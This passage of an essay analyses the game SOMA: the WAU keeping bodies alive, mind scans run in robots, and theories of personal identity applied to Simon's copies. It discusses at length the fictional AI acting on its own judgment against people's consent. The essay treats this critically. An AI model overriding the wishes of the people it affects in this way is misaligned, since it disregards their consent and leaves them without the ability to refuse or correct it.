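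If a life requires *agency*, the ability to act on one's own decisions, then Sarah had one until Simon took the ARK. She was ill and alone, but she had a job to do and did it. Losing that job may be why she made her request when she did. But Akers passes this test better than anyone at Theta. He travelled, made plans and carried them out, yet nobody would say the WAU treated him well. A paralysed patient who enjoys their days would rank far below him.

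Sarah's case is the easiest to judge by consent, because she can say what she wants and has said it. People who are unconscious can't give or refuse consent. Doctors resuscitate patients without asking, on the assumption that most people would want it, so the WAU did nothing unusual when it started work on Ross before he had agreed. But doctors ask as soon as the patient can answer, and the WAU seems never to have asked Amy, who could have answered for much of a year. Asking the sleepers would mean waking them in a ruined station, and some might choose the dream for that reason alone. Their answer would still be worth more than an outsider's guess, but it is hard to call a choice between a pleasant illusion and a slow death free.

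That leaves prospects, meaning some chance of things getting better. Almost nobody on PATHOS-II had any after the comet hit in January 2103. By this standard, almost everyone in the crew stopped having a life that day, including those who went on working, arguing and making friends for months afterwards.

"How to Climb a Mountain", one of the *SOMA Short Stories*, works as a counterexample. Antjie Coetzee, who operated the space gun at Tau, has given up hope of surviving. Before she dies, she wants to feel something other than "frustration, pain, or hunger", and to feel it as a human being rather than an animal. She climbs more than five kilometres up the outside of the gun's barrel to a platform on the surface, knowing that the air there is toxic. She puts on someone else's clothes, cooks a meal, takes a chair and a book of Keats out into the sun, and dies happy that evening. She has no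 future, but her last day is more obviously part of a life than anything the WAU has arranged for Amy.

The story makes her choice look easier than it would be by giving her good weather, a full pantry and a fairly painless death. In the game's own logs, Ross describes an earlier trip she made in November to look for food in a place everyone knew was empty. He thought she wanted a chance to die without taking responsibility for it. This is a much bleaker picture of her, and a reminder that a wish to die can come from despair as well as from a settled view of what a life should contain.

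Consent, awareness and prospects work better as criteria when they are used for different questions. If someone can speak for themselves, as Sarah can, their consent should settle whether they go on living. If they can't, their awareness and prospects bear on how much waiting harms them and what they might gain from it. The sleepers remain a hard case however these criteria are combined.

### The argument for keeping a body going

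The best defence of what the WAU does to bodies is that death is final, while almost any other condition might improve. 1minus1is0 thinks the WAU was keeping every living person alive until it could find something better, perhaps a robot body to which it could physically transfer the original mind. Felblood, another of Shamus's readers, argues that when you can revive the dead and heal nearly any injury, "time and trial and error are on your side". Intensive care rests on similar reasoning. Nobody would choose to spend their life unconscious on a ventilator, but people do recover from that state.

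Ross is the best evidence for this view. If the WAU could turn a corpse into a man who makes plans and argues for them, it might easily be able to restore the sleepers at Theta, who never died. A defender can also argue that disconnecting the sleepers risks more than keeping them alive. They lose some months in a dream if the WAU keeps them alive and later fails, but they lose everything if someone disconnects them when it would have succeeded.

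But the defence that the WAU keeps people alive as a bridge to recovery needs some sign that they recover. Ivashkin and Auclair came back only as far as a coma. Amy has been attached to the wall for about a year, with no reported improvement. The WAU did keep trying with copied minds. It tried and failed at the Upsilon pilot seat in May 2103, then succeeded there with Simon exactly a year later. It made no comparable series of attempts to free the people it had already attached to its growths. Decius, one of Shamus's readers, suspects that it counts them as successes. Felblood disagrees, but if Decius is right, the WAU has no reason to look for anything better and the defence fails.

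Waiting is also harder on some patients than on others. It could be almost harmless for a sleeper with good dreams, which makes Theta the strongest case for patience. It is very hard on Amy because she is awake. A player called RossisBoss brought her up for roughly this reason in reply to 1minus1is0, and couldn't see how anyone could look at her and think stopping the WAU was unreasonable. In a case like Sarah's, the patient has already considered and declined the offer of more time.

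The defence also has to account for the WAU's revival of Ross, Ivashkin and Auclair after they had died. Death doesn't reliably rule out recovery on a station with a working WAU, so the machine could have let Amy die in May 2103, preserved her body and tried to revive her once it could do so properly. A defender might answer that two of those three revivals went badly, and that a living body is probably a better starting point than a dead one. That is a reasonable judgement of the odds, but Amy has suffered for it whenever she has been conscious over the past year.

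## Human minds in machine bodies: Carl Semken, Robin Bass and the making of Simon

The WAU also preserved people by running their scans in machines. It could do this without waiting for anyone to fall ill, and some of the people it copied were still alive and working in the next room.

### How the WAU came by its scans

*Timeline of events in SOMA* calls it "likely" that the WAU scanned Carl Semken in January 2103, during the session in the pilot seat that left him nauseous. He was repairing a burnt-out heat shield, and the report on the job mentions the electromagnetic spike but no scan. This is a good guess, because a robot at Upsilon later runs a copy of his mind and Catherine can't have supplied the scan. He died in May, and she didn't start scanning people for the ARK until July.

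His colleagues could see that the seats were making people ill, but they didn't know why. Gavin Finley, a technician, was unconscious for thirty hours after trying to steer a group of robots, and at some point Jane Adams ordered her crew to stop using the seats. On 22 June, after successful tests of her own scanner, Catherine concluded that the WAU had been stealing scans through the seats for some time. She had copied its technique, and later used it to scan her colleagues in a converted pilot seat.

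The WAU put most of its scans into whatever machinery was available. A factory at Upsilon kept building robots until the staff shut it down. In "A Beast Like Any Other", one of the *SOMA Short Stories*, perhaps a hundred rogue machines roam Upsilon's corridors, fighting each other and screaming in human voices. The crew try to tell themselves that these are only robots. An Aarhus University page on the game distinguishes such machines from the WAU's other kind of body, which it assembled from corpses and robotic parts. Simon has the second kind of body.

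### Carl Semken

In Assembly B, a production hall at Upsilon, the copy of Semken lies on the floor in a one-armed robot body and asks for help in a man's voice. When Simon asks whether he is human, he points to his arms and legs as if the answer were obvious. According to *Why SOMA Matters*, he was steering a drone when there was an accident. The SOMA Wiki article on mockingbirds adds that Simon can't convince him he isn't human and that trying only frustrates him. The real Semken lies dead in a corridor nearby, and Simon can use the number on his badge to log in to the station's computers.

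Simon needs to power up the communications centre to reach Catherine, but the generator can't supply every room. Gamepressure's *Comm station* describes two ways round this. Simon can cut the power to Assembly B, which hurts the robot Carl Semken, or to a room called Flow Control, which lets a hostile machine come up the stairs after him. The SOMA Wiki walkthrough recommends the first as a safe shortcut but warns of "distasteful consequences". Semken wails in agony when Simon pulls the lever. The wiki attributes this to power surging through him, although the lever is supposed to turn the power off. A player who can't bear it can pull the lever back and take the other route.

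Talking to Semken is optional, so a player in a hurry could torment him without hearing any of his story. In the original game, the player has a decent excuse for hurting him, since the machine on the stairs can kill Simon. Safe Mode removes most of that excuse, because nothing in that mode can kill Simon.

Simon has no such choice with Vigdis Jonsdottir, the Upsilon dispatcher. Her copy is feeding off a control board, and he has to pull out its cables to restart the station's power. She pleads with him to reconnect her, then dies.

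### Robin Bass

Robin Bass was a technician at Theta who died in August 2103, soon after Catherine scanned her. A robot running her scan lies on the seabed outside Theta's entrance and believes she is inside the ARK. According to the SOMA Wiki, she enjoys meeting Simon but is puzzled that nobody else is there. She tells him she worries that this may not be the ARK, and Simon can't bring himself to tell her that it isn't.

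The player can remove Bass's power source, which makes her panic and shut down. The player seems to gain nothing by doing this. Gamepressure's *On the way to the Theta station* has Simon open the gate with a switch in a box beside it, and treats the robot only as someone to talk to.

Bass's mistake is easier to understand than Semken's. "The Coin Flip" describes her scan, during which she repeatedly whispers "please", hoping to wake up in the ARK. When the helmet lifts, she is still in the chair, and she weeps. The scan contains none of that disappointment because it stops at the moment of copying. A copy started from it would remember hoping for the ARK, find herself somewhere new, and naturally conclude that she had reached it.

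Her belief also helps to date the scan, because a copy made during one of Bass's earlier sessions in a pilot seat wouldn't have known about the ARK. The WAU must have obtained Catherine's file or made its own copy at about the same time.

It is hard to call her case a failure. She has company for a few minutes and believes she has got what she most wanted. If Simon told her the truth, she would learn that she is alone on the seabed in a broken machine. But she is already beginning to doubt this belief, and when Simon leaves she has nothing to do except think about it.

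### Why the robots don't notice

In its post for the PlayStation Blog, Frictional compares the game's world to *anosognosia*, a condition in which people are unaware of their own disability. After a stroke, someone may have a limp arm and deny that anything is wrong with it. When asked to move it, they agree and then act as if they had. If a doctor presses them, they may say they don't feel like moving it right now, or even that the arm belongs to somebody else. Frictional finds this frightening because these patients are as sure of their bodies as anyone else.

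The description is broadly right but slightly simplified. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term in 1914, and the denial of paralysis is most common after damage to the right side of the brain, which affects the left side of the body. The patients Frictional describes are otherwise fully clear-headed, but real patients often have other impairments. One is *hemineglect*, which a cognitive science graduate describes in the forum post *SOMA and Personal Identity*. A patient with it may eat from only the right half of a plate and insist that the meal is finished. Clinicians treat disowning a limb as a separate symptom, although it often accompanies the denial. In many patients the denial fades within days or weeks.

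Neurologists still disagree about the cause. According to one influential account, the brain predicts what a movement will feel like before making it. If damage prevents the brain from registering that the arm stayed still, the patient experiences the prediction as the movement itself. Other accounts place more emphasis on a failure to revise beliefs despite contrary evidence. Several things may have to go wrong at once.

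The robots' problem is almost the opposite of a stroke patient's. The patient has a damaged brain in the body it has always had, while Semken's copy presumably has a sound brain in a body it never learned to use. The account based on prediction could still apply to him, because his brain would keep expecting two arms and two legs, but it doesn't explain why he can't learn from looking at himself.

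Part of the answer may be that he was a robot pilot. Someone in a pilot seat expects to see metal arms, and if the WAU copied him there, the seat is the last thing he remembers. At Delta, a robot running the mind of his fellow pilot Javid Goya thinks Goya is still steering it from a distance. This is false, but reasonable given what Goya remembers.

Finley's copy in "A Beast Like Any Other" is closer to a stroke patient. He comes round after an explosion and helps his colleague Louise Meuron cross Upsilon to switch on some batteries. He forces open a powered door with his bare hands and is pleased with himself. He notices for the first time how small Meuron is. He takes each clue about his body as a fact about something else. Meuron leads him home, where he meets the real Finley. Semken, still alive at this point, reaches into the copy's stomach to pull out a power cord, and the copy wonders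 where the blood is. Semken tells him gently that it will be over soon, while the real Finley shouts at them to "just kill it already".

The robot in Frictional Games' *Item #4017*, an in-fiction report on the promotional website, is less composed. It prised open another robot, took out the AI unit and went through the motions of eating it, making noises like smacking lips. It seems to have kept a human appetite, though it had no mouth or stomach. It then introduced itself as Adam Golaski, the chief engineer at Omicron, and took itself apart during the night.

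Andrade explains such breakdowns through *embodied cognition*, the theory that how a body senses and moves shapes how its owner thinks. If so, even a perfect brain scan leaves out part of the mind. *Games as Critical Literature* (2023), a chapter from the University at Buffalo, also applies embodied cognition to Soma but focuses on what players get out of the experience. It treats the game as a case study in how playing with identities can lead to new encounters with difference and with unfamiliar kinds of embodiment. Players can enjoy being Simon, but they chose to take on his body and can leave it, while Golaski's copy could leave its body only by dismantling itself.

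### Building Simon

On 9 May 2103, days after Semken's death, an unidentified user at Upsilon started a "WAU setup" on the pilot seat where Simon would later wake. The computer flagged the program as unreliable and blocked it, so the attempt may never have produced a mind. The plant was on emergency power by then, with thirteen days' supply left. *Timeline of events in SOMA* does not name the intended subject, but the body can't have been Imogen Reed's, because she was alive and working at Theta that summer.

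The attempt of 9 May 2104 used a file labelled with David Munshi's name and the year 2015. One command was unavailable, but another, with "WAU" in its name, ran to completion. Simon's scan was now running on a cortex chip in Reed's dead body. (Whether that makes him the Simon who sat down in Munshi's chair is a separate question.)

Nobody knows how the body got into the seat. In the discussion that 1minus1is0 started, one player suspected that the small robot at the foot of the seat had put it there. Another had noticed that this robot was dead, presumably with its cortex chip missing, and that a thin trail of blood led up to the seat. That would explain where the chip came from, but not who moved it.

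According to Haywire Magazine's *Storyplay*, Simon's scan was one of the first ever made, and programmers used it as a standard template for complex AIs. The WAU may have picked it because it was well tested rather than because of anything in Simon's character.

The text on the seat's screen at least fits his history. It includes DAVID, GRAPH, LEGACY and TRAUMA, which could refer to Munshi, the *neurograph* (the game's word for a brain scan), the old file and the car crash. It also includes the sequence "CONCEPT SOUL OK DEAD RESTORE RESTORE REED SAVE".

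To read all this as a program, 1minus1is0 has to supply most of it himself. The screen doesn't define any of the words, so he guesses their functions from their ordinary English meanings. Where the grammar of his program breaks down, he supposes that one thought has ended and another has begun, and he leaves question marks against some of the steps. He also suggests that the missing definitions are in "CDATA", a label at the start of the string. In real computing, CDATA marks a block of text that a program should read as plain characters, not formatting. Such a block can contain code, but the label doesn't define anything. The string could just as well be a list of search terms. 1minus1is0 asked other players for text from other terminals to translate, which would have been a fair test, since a real language should work the same way across terminals.

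### Why Simon stayed sane

Mikael Hedberg, who wrote the game, told Andrade that Simon was the first stable "human" the WAU made, with an intact sense of self and enough presence in the real world. He said the others had too many flaws, or their new bodies were too unlike their old ones for their minds to accept. The critic at Haywire Magazine similarly suggests that Simon partly works because his body is partly human, with two arms and two legs, and he can walk.

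He also wakes up in circumstances that don't immediately contradict his memories. He sat down in a chair for a scan, and he wakes up in one. There are no mirrors, and he sees his body only in first person, as the player does. Hedberg thinks this matters a great deal, because people accept whatever they are from moment to moment without examining it. Simon gets used to the truth gradually. Andrade suggested that the others broke down because they had to face it all at once, and Hedberg agreed.

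On this view Simon shares the robots' delusion but is better placed to live with it. *SOMA and Personal Identity* points out that he keeps making excuses for his strange body, his sudden possession of a flashlight and his ability to breathe underwater. The author considers this a case of anosognosia in its own right and thinks players who complain about how slow Simon is have missed the point. Unlike Semken, though, Simon eventually accepts the evidence.

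Two cases count against the idea that a human body is what matters. Catherine has no human body, first inhabiting a broken robot and then a handheld computer, but she copes better than Simon. Haywire's critic credits her sense of purpose, and Andrade wonders whether she had simply thought about it more than anyone else. The other case is a robot from a scene that Frictional cut, described in design notes found by a player called BrokenJadeMirror. The robot is made from a suit, much like Simon, and sits in a corner mumbling, sure that it is human and too traumatised to do anything. The notes suggest that at one stage the designers didn't think a human shape was enough for a mind to cope.

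Hedberg isn't sure that Simon and Catherine are unharmed, either. They can judge reality correctly, but their behaviour may have changed in ways that neither can see. No one left on the station knew Simon before 2015, so nobody could tell him if he had changed.

Simon is poor evidence that the WAU was learning. Trial and error works when someone compares the results, keeps what helped and changes one thing at a time. With Simon, the WAU used an older scan, a dead woman's body and a quiet room, and any of these might have made the difference. There is also no sign of steady improvement before him. The WAU did change its approach and get a better result, as its defenders can say, but a machine that made enough copies in enough kinds of body might produce one sane person by luck, and it would need to understand why he was sane before it could make another.

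The WAU also left its failures conscious and running, with Semken on the factory floor and Bass on the seabed, instead of scrapping them as an engineer might scrap a prototype. 1minus1is0 takes this as a sign of respect, since the WAU seems to regard every running copy as a separate human being and never shuts one down if it can avoid it. That may be why the WAU kept Semken running, but it does little to comfort him.

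### Whether a robot's pain counts

In an interview with Game Developer, Thomas Grip asks why it is wrong to hurt anyone. He thinks most people would agree that it is wrong because the victim has a bad experience. Kicking a metal can doesn't wrong the can, because it can't experience anything. This raises the question of why Semken's screams should matter to a player who is sure that robots can't have experiences.

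One view is that Semken's robot makes the sounds of a man in pain but has nobody inside to feel it. 421 compares this to Descartes's view, since abandoned, that animals were mere automatons. The crew in "A Beast Like Any Other" hold, or try to hold, the same view of their robots, but Meuron is in tears while Semken unplugs one.

The other answer is that pain depends on how a mind works, not on what it is made of. 421 credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with the idea that a non-organic system could have processes we know only from living things, and gives the calculator as an example. The calculator is a weak example because it gets its sums right without feeling anything, and a sceptic would say that Semken also functions without feeling. His scan is a stronger case because it copies the workings of a brain that did feel pain, not just its outward behaviour.

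Philosophers call the difficulty behind this the *problem of other minds*. Each of us knows our own experience directly but can only infer anyone else's. In its PlayStation post, Frictional gives the usual solution, that we assume other people feel as we do because they look and act enough like us. Frictional adds that this can fail even with humans, since some patients who seemed to be in a coma turned out to have been aware for years.

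Semken acts like a person but doesn't look like one. The web series *Transmissions* has the reverse, a machine with the face of Adam Golaski's daughter Lissa. She was never on the station, and according to the SOMA Wiki, the WAU seems to have had no scan of her, only voice recordings, so the machine stutters and talks nonsense. It looks far more human than Semken, but there is much less reason to think it can suffer, because knowing where a mind came from is stronger evidence than looks or speech.

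After leaving Upsilon, players get another reason to think Semken has experiences when they learn that Simon is also a scan on a chip. If Simon has experiences, it is hard to see why Semken wouldn't. A sceptic could reply that seeing through Simon's eyes doesn't prove he has experiences, since games have also shown the view from the nose of a missile, but that sceptic would have no reason to care what happens to Simon either.

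The game awards no points for kindness or cruelty, and Grip says the choices are there to stop players from moving on without thinking. At Delta, Simon needs a part from a robot, and *Game Developer* describes beating down a cheerful one that wanders about talking to itself. 1minus1is0 mentions a welding drone, which doesn't talk, as another possible victim. He thinks killing it is just as evil, because its chip has almost the same capacity, but he concedes that nobody has shown there was a person on the chip.

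Even people who accept that scans have feelings may doubt that hurting one matters much. In *SOMA EP10*, Shamus Young discusses a scene at Theta in which Simon and Catherine wake a copy of their colleague Brandon Wan to get information out of him. Young was not troubled by it, because they were acting for the sake of their own survival and only upset Wan slightly, for twenty seconds that he wouldn't remember. He says he might have reacted differently to physical pain. Forgetting spares Wan any lasting distress, but the twenty seconds are still unpleasant. Few patients would agree to surgery without an anaesthetic, even if they were promised a drug that would wipe their memory afterwards.

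Critical Video Game Studies raises the question of whether the minds in these robots really die when other versions of them are already on the ARK. A copy might make a death less of a loss, but it doesn't relieve the pain of the mind in the robot. Carl Semken died two months before Catherine's project began, so he has no copy on the ARK unless she found a scan of him somewhere else.

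## Simon Jarrett and the question of which copy is him

Whether a copy on the ARK would have helped Carl Semken depends on how a copy relates to the original person. The game explores this mainly through Simon. By the end, there have been four Simons, and the player has played as each of them.

### Toronto, Omicron and Phi

Simon-1 is the bookshop worker who visits David Munshi in Toronto in May 2015 for a scan, which Munshi promises will hurt about as much as having his picture taken. The screen goes black for a moment. The player doesn't see Simon-1 get up, go home and die within weeks. Instead, the view resumes in 2104 with Simon-2, whom the WAU has started up in Imogen Reed's body. Simon-2 has Simon-1's memories up to the scan but none from his last weeks, so it seems to him that he closed his eyes during the scan and opened them somewhere else.

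The player meets four Simons. In a 2018 post about the game on the American Philosophical Association's blog, philosophy graduate student Jenelle Salisbury imagines thousands more, each convinced that his scan had gone badly wrong.

Simon is copied a second time at Omicron, because Simon-2's body can't withstand the pressure of the abyss. He sits in a scanner chair, Catherine starts the machine, and the player's view fades to white and returns inside a new suit that already holds a dead researcher's body. As the new copy, Simon-3, gets used to his hands, he hears his own voice coming from Simon-2, who is still in the chair.

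Simon-2 then loses consciousness, and the player can kill him or leave him to wake up. The choice doesn't affect the rest of the game. Salisbury killed him because she thought he didn't deserve to wake up there thinking the scan had failed. If Simon-2 is left alive, Joshua Calixto, in *It's Always Heads*, expects the station to implode and kill him, while a reviewer at Tampere University imagines Simon-3 going back to find him and start some sort of community. Simon-3 is furious with Catherine. Salisbury thinks he hadn't realised until then that the man in Toronto went on living, and had imagined he was frozen for a century.

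At Phi, Simon-3 loads the ARK into the gun, plugs Catherine in and takes the pilot seat. One button starts both the upload and the launch, with a twenty-second countdown. The upload finishes at the last moment, and Simon-3 is overjoyed. The view dissolves into static and white, then returns to the same seat, but the ARK is gone. He accuses Catherine of tricking him. She answers that they made it, and that the two of them only lost the coin toss. He shouts that the people on the ARK are not them. Then her chip burns out, he begs her not to leave him alone, and the credits roll.

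After the credits, the player becomes Simon-4, who wakes in a cave with human hands and walks out among trees in the sun. A terminal beside the path shows him questions about how his senses are working, how connected he feels to his body and whether this new world has any meaning for him. He then meets Catherine, with a city behind her, and the last shot shows the ARK in space. Simon-4 doesn't know about the quarrel on the seabed because it happened after the upload.

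| Copying | Who exists afterwards | Memories they share | Whose view the player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 2015 | Simon-1, and a file that becomes Simon-2 in 2104 | Simon's life up to the scan | Simon-2 |
| Omicron, 2104 | Simon-2 (unless the player kills him) and Simon-3 | The same, plus Simon-2's time on the station | Simon-3 |
| Phi, 2104 | Simon-3 and Simon-4 | The same, plus Simon-3's journey through the abyss | Simon-3, then Simon-4 after the credits |

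If the player's perspective had always stayed with the Simon who was scanned, the game would have ended in Toronto with Simon-1's death. The player would have arrived on the ARK if the perspective had always moved to the copy, but might never have thought about the Simon still sitting at Phi.

### The view that the original stays

The simplest account of the ending is that Simon-3 was never going to be transferred to the ARK. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a theory that would support this, although Parfit doesn't hold it himself. Under the Physical Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past only if enough of the earlier person's brain survives as the later person's brain, and this continuity has not branched. People who believe this would refuse to enter a machine that destroyed them on Earth and rebuilt them on Mars, because they would expect to die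 in it.

Simon-2 and his successors have no brains, so the theory needs a small change to fit them. If the cortex chip takes the brain's place, Simon-3 stays with his chip on the seabed and Simon-4 is somebody new. This agrees with what Simon-3 shouts at Catherine, but by the same reasoning he began to exist at Omicron, he is at most two days old, and the car crash he remembers happened to another man. The Tampere reviewer notes the irony of a copy dismissing other copies in this way.

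Karolina Sawa (2025), in *Fragmented Minds*, also thinks that the original stays. She compares a scan to copying a file from a computer to a pen drive, which leaves the first file where it was. Since Simon's biological life ended in 2015, she concludes that the Simon of the game is a different individual. Asking him wouldn't settle the matter, since any of the four Simons would say that he was Simon. Sawa quotes Olle Häggström's warning that people who had been through such a process would all feel like the same person as before, whether or not they were.

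### Parfit on surviving without identity

Parfit tells a story that closely resembles the launch. A man often travels to Mars by a machine that records every cell of his body, destroys it and builds an exact replica at the other end. One day a new model scans him without destroying him. He walks out of the cubicle and complains that the machine isn't working. The attendant says it is, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars. He learns that the new scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. His replica, who is healthy, promises to look after his family and finish his book.

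Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. He grants that the replica is a different person, because when one pinches himself, the other feels nothing. But he rejects the conclusion most people would draw, that the traveller's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

He argues for this partly through a case of *fission*, in which one person has two equally good continuations. Surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the body of one of his brothers, and both men wake up with his character and memories. Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival* lists the four possible results: he survives as neither man, as the first, as the second or as both. Nothing favours the first man over the second. He can't be both, because they are two people who may lead quite different lives. But if he is neither, he has died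 because both transplants succeeded, even though he would have survived if only one had.

Some invented numbers make that last result look stranger. Suppose each transplant has a 70 per cent chance of working, independently of the other. If a patient tries both, there is a 49 per cent chance that both work, a 42 per cent chance that exactly one does and a 9 per cent chance that neither does. Almost everybody would rather try both, but anyone who thinks fission is as bad as death must advise him to try only one, since trying both lowers his chance of avoiding both fission and failure from 70 per cent to 42.

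In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) reduces the argument to two premises. He would not be identical to each of the resulting people, but his relation to each of them would contain everything that matters. So identity can't be what matters in survival. He proposes that what matters is *relation R*, which consists of direct mental links, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, and overlapping chains of such links.

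The Simon who presses the button at Phi has this relation both to the man who is still in the seat a minute later and to the man on the ARK. On Parfit's view, he has good reason to look forward to the ARK, whether or not the person who wakes there is strictly him. Catherine seems to take a similar view when she says they made it.

Simon-3 can't take much comfort from this once the launch is over. Having a replica addresses the fear of Parfit's traveller, who is afraid of ceasing to exist, but Simon-3 is afraid of being alone in the dark, and Simon-4's happiness doesn't change that. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, distinguishes direct concern for one's own future, such as the dread of pain, from the concern that comes from wanting to achieve something or protect someone. The launch gives Simon-3 everything he could want of the second kind, but his direct concern is for the man in the seat,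 who will be lonely whichever theory of identity is true.

The theory has a harsher consequence at Omicron. If relation R is what matters, Simon-2 has what matters in survival even if the player kills him in the chair, because Simon-3 carries on with all but a few minutes of his memories. On the physical view, Simon-2 loses his whole future, like anyone who dies in their sleep. The player has to decide whether to kill him without knowing which theory is right, and without asking Simon-2, who could answer only after waking.

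### Lewis on two people in one seat

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit about relation R but also wanted to keep the common belief that identity is what matters. To hold both views, he claimed that the two people who result from fission both existed before it. On his account, a person is a series of *stages*, each a brief slice of a life, and two people can share stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

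Counted this way, four people share the chair in Toronto. One dies in 2015. The other three wake together at Upsilon and share everything that happens to Simon-2 until Omicron, where one stays in the chair and two leave in the suit. Those two separate at Phi. Lewis allows people to be counted as one while they coincide, so Munshi was right to think he had one patient.

Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), objected that this makes the number of people in a room depend on what will happen later. He compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. His main objection was that Lewis's account comforts the wrong person. If we call the shared stage in the pilot seat S, and the later stages on the seabed and the ARK S3 and S4, then Simon-3 is made up of S and S3, and Simon-4 of S and S4. S has relation R to S4, so if relation R is what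 matters, Simon-3 has what matters. But S4 is not part of Simon-3, so if identity is what matters, he doesn't have it. Lewis can show only that S and S4 both belong to Simon-4.

In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) replied that the person in his own example who corresponds to Simon-3 could not have had a wish about himself alone. Two people who share a stage also share its thoughts, so when the thought in the pilot seat is "let me reach the ARK", "me" does not pick out a single person. The closest they can come is to wish that at least one of them will make it (the weak wish) or that all of them will (the strong wish). Only the weak wish could come true at Phi, and it does. Lewis thinks the weak wish is the one that matters. If the failure of the strong wish deprived one man of what he wanted, it would also deprive the other, but the one who fares well after fission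 obviously has what he wanted.

He illustrates the weak wish with an idea from a Justin Leiber novel that is close to what happened in Toronto. Someone records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, the latest recording goes into the blank brain of a fresh body. Anyone who would find this fairly satisfactory, leaving aside the new body, mainly has the weak wish.

The reply works for the moment before the launch, but a minute later the two men no longer share any thoughts, and Simon-3 plainly wishes that he himself were on the ARK. Lewis may be right that Simon-3 couldn't have had quite that wish while he was pressing the button.

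### Whether a slower method would have helped

Some people who distrust copying think they would survive if tiny devices replaced their neurons a few at a time. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that this preference is inconsistent. It compares gradual replacement with freezing, slicing and scanning a brain, then building an artificial one from the data, and assumes that both methods produce exactly the same object.

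Wiley and Koene place a third method between scan-and-copy and gradual replacement, in which devices replace all the neurons at once. It differs from scan-and-copy only in distance, because each device sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns from its neuron instead of across a room, and from gradual replacement only in speed. Even gradual replacement would have to deal with 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive at one distance or speed and die at a slightly greater one, and they find it just as hard to believe that one person gradually fades into another. They conclude that either both scan-and-copy and gradual replacement preserve the person or neither does, and they favour the first answer.

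They judge each method by its product. Someone who holds the physical view will say that history matters too, as it does to a collector who wants the original painting and not an atom-for-atom forgery. Parfit explains the absence of a sharp boundary differently. In *A Response*, he considers a similar series in which duplicates replace more and more of a person's cells. He concludes that whether the person survives in the middle cases is an empty question, as is whether a lapsed club survives when some people later start one with the same name and rules.

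Even if Wiley and Koene are right, a slower upload that left Simon-3's chip running would not have helped him. Their comparison covers only methods that destroy the original. If Catherine's machine had wiped his chip during the countdown, Simon-4 would have been the only Simon at the launch who could describe the upload, and he would have described a perfect transfer. Players might well have believed him. But anyone who thinks Simon-3 stays behind when his chip survives should also think that wiping it would have killed him.

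For cases where the original survives, Wiley and Koene recommend the theory of *branching identity* and refer readers to Michael Cerullo's *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015). They describe it as the idea that a mind can split into several descendants, all with an equal claim to continue the mind they came from. According to this theory, Simon has split into two people by the end of the countdown, and keeping the old chip doesn't make Simon-3 the original and Simon-4 the copy.

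This is probably the most natural description of the launch. It avoids Lewis's conclusion that more than one Simon was already sitting in the chair in Toronto, and it lets Simon say that he will survive as each copy. On Parfit's theory he can't say this of both, though he doesn't need to. The drawback is that "the same person" no longer behaves like identity, because Simon-3 and Simon-4 are each the same person as the man who pressed the button but not the same person as each other.

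Wiley and Koene find that drawback easier to accept because people already talk this way about books and songs, which can exist in many copies without anyone asking which is the real one. Sawa uses the pen drive comparison to make the opposite point, although both comparisons rely on the same facts about copying. People accept this about songs because a song, unlike a person, can't be unhappy about where it is stored.

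### The coin toss

In a passage Calixto quotes from the game's case files, Robin Bass is about to be scanned and tells Catherine she is nervous about the coin toss. Catherine says she wishes people wouldn't think of it like that, but by the launch she uses the phrase herself. The Tampere reviewer believes Catherine knows the idea is false and uses it to keep Simon going.

The coin toss explanation is certainly false if it means that a mind has a one in two chance of moving to the new body. A scan leaves the first mind where it was, and no step in the process selects a body at random. The player appears to win the toss twice and then lose because the designers chose which Simon's view to show after each scan, and the order is the same in every playthrough.

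The phrase is also misleading because Simon-3 isn't gambling with anything. He stays on the seabed whether or not he presses the button, and pressing it puts another Simon on the ARK. He loses nothing through the upload itself, though he loses Catherine in the argument afterwards.

The coin toss also has a more charitable reading. Suppose Simon-3 had known exactly how the machine worked, and that after the upload both successors kept their eyes shut for a few seconds and felt nothing that revealed where they were. Both would remember pressing the button and know that one Simon was now on the ARK and one on the seabed, but neither would know which of them he was. Even a complete description of the world wouldn't help, because it would include both Simons without showing which one he was.

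With nothing to favour either answer, each copy could reasonably give a probability of one half to being on the ARK. If both bet ten dollars at even odds that they were, one would win ten and the other would lose ten, like two people betting on opposite sides of a fair coin toss.

But the one half comes from the number of successors, and nothing in the machine corresponds to it. If Catherine had run three copies on the ARK, there would have been four Simons with their eyes shut, and each should have put his chance of being on the ARK at three in four. This assumes that all four deserve equal weight, which seems natural but doesn't follow from logic alone. By running more copies, she could have brought the figure as close to certainty as she liked without helping the Simon on the seabed at all.

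Simon-3's uncertainty would have ended as soon as he noticed the seat under him. Bass's uncertainty is harder to justify because she was nervous beforehand. She could already have known that one Bass would get up from the chair and another would wake in the ARK, so it isn't obvious what she had left to be unsure of.

Philosophers of physics have argued about a similar puzzle. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results produces both, in separate branches of the world. In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) argue that an experimenter who knows this can still be uncertain about what will happen. They build on Lewis's idea that there are already two people before the split, and propose interpreting ordinary sentences so that speakers can't say in advance which branch is theirs. On this reading, "I will wake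 up on the ARK", said in the pilot seat, is true of Simon-4 and false of Simon-3. Both say it at once, and neither can tell which of the two he is.

Lewis would not have accepted this. He argued that the two people in the seat share a single thought, so "me" can't refer to one of them in his thought and to the other in the other's. Tappenden (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, also questions a central assumption of the proposal and asks for more argument. Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace reply*, answer that they want a serviceable account of how people use words like "I", not deep truths about identity. They add that if the Everett interpretation is right, the world has always branched, so all the evidence about how people use "I" is evidence about how the word works under branching.

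That defence doesn't carry over to PATHOS-II. Human language developed among people who had never been copied, so the crew have no long-established way of talking about someone with two futures in the same world. Bass could adopt the rule that Saunders and Wallace propose, and would then count as uncertain. But she could just as well adopt a different rule and say she expected both results. Her choice of rule wouldn't change what was going to happen to her.

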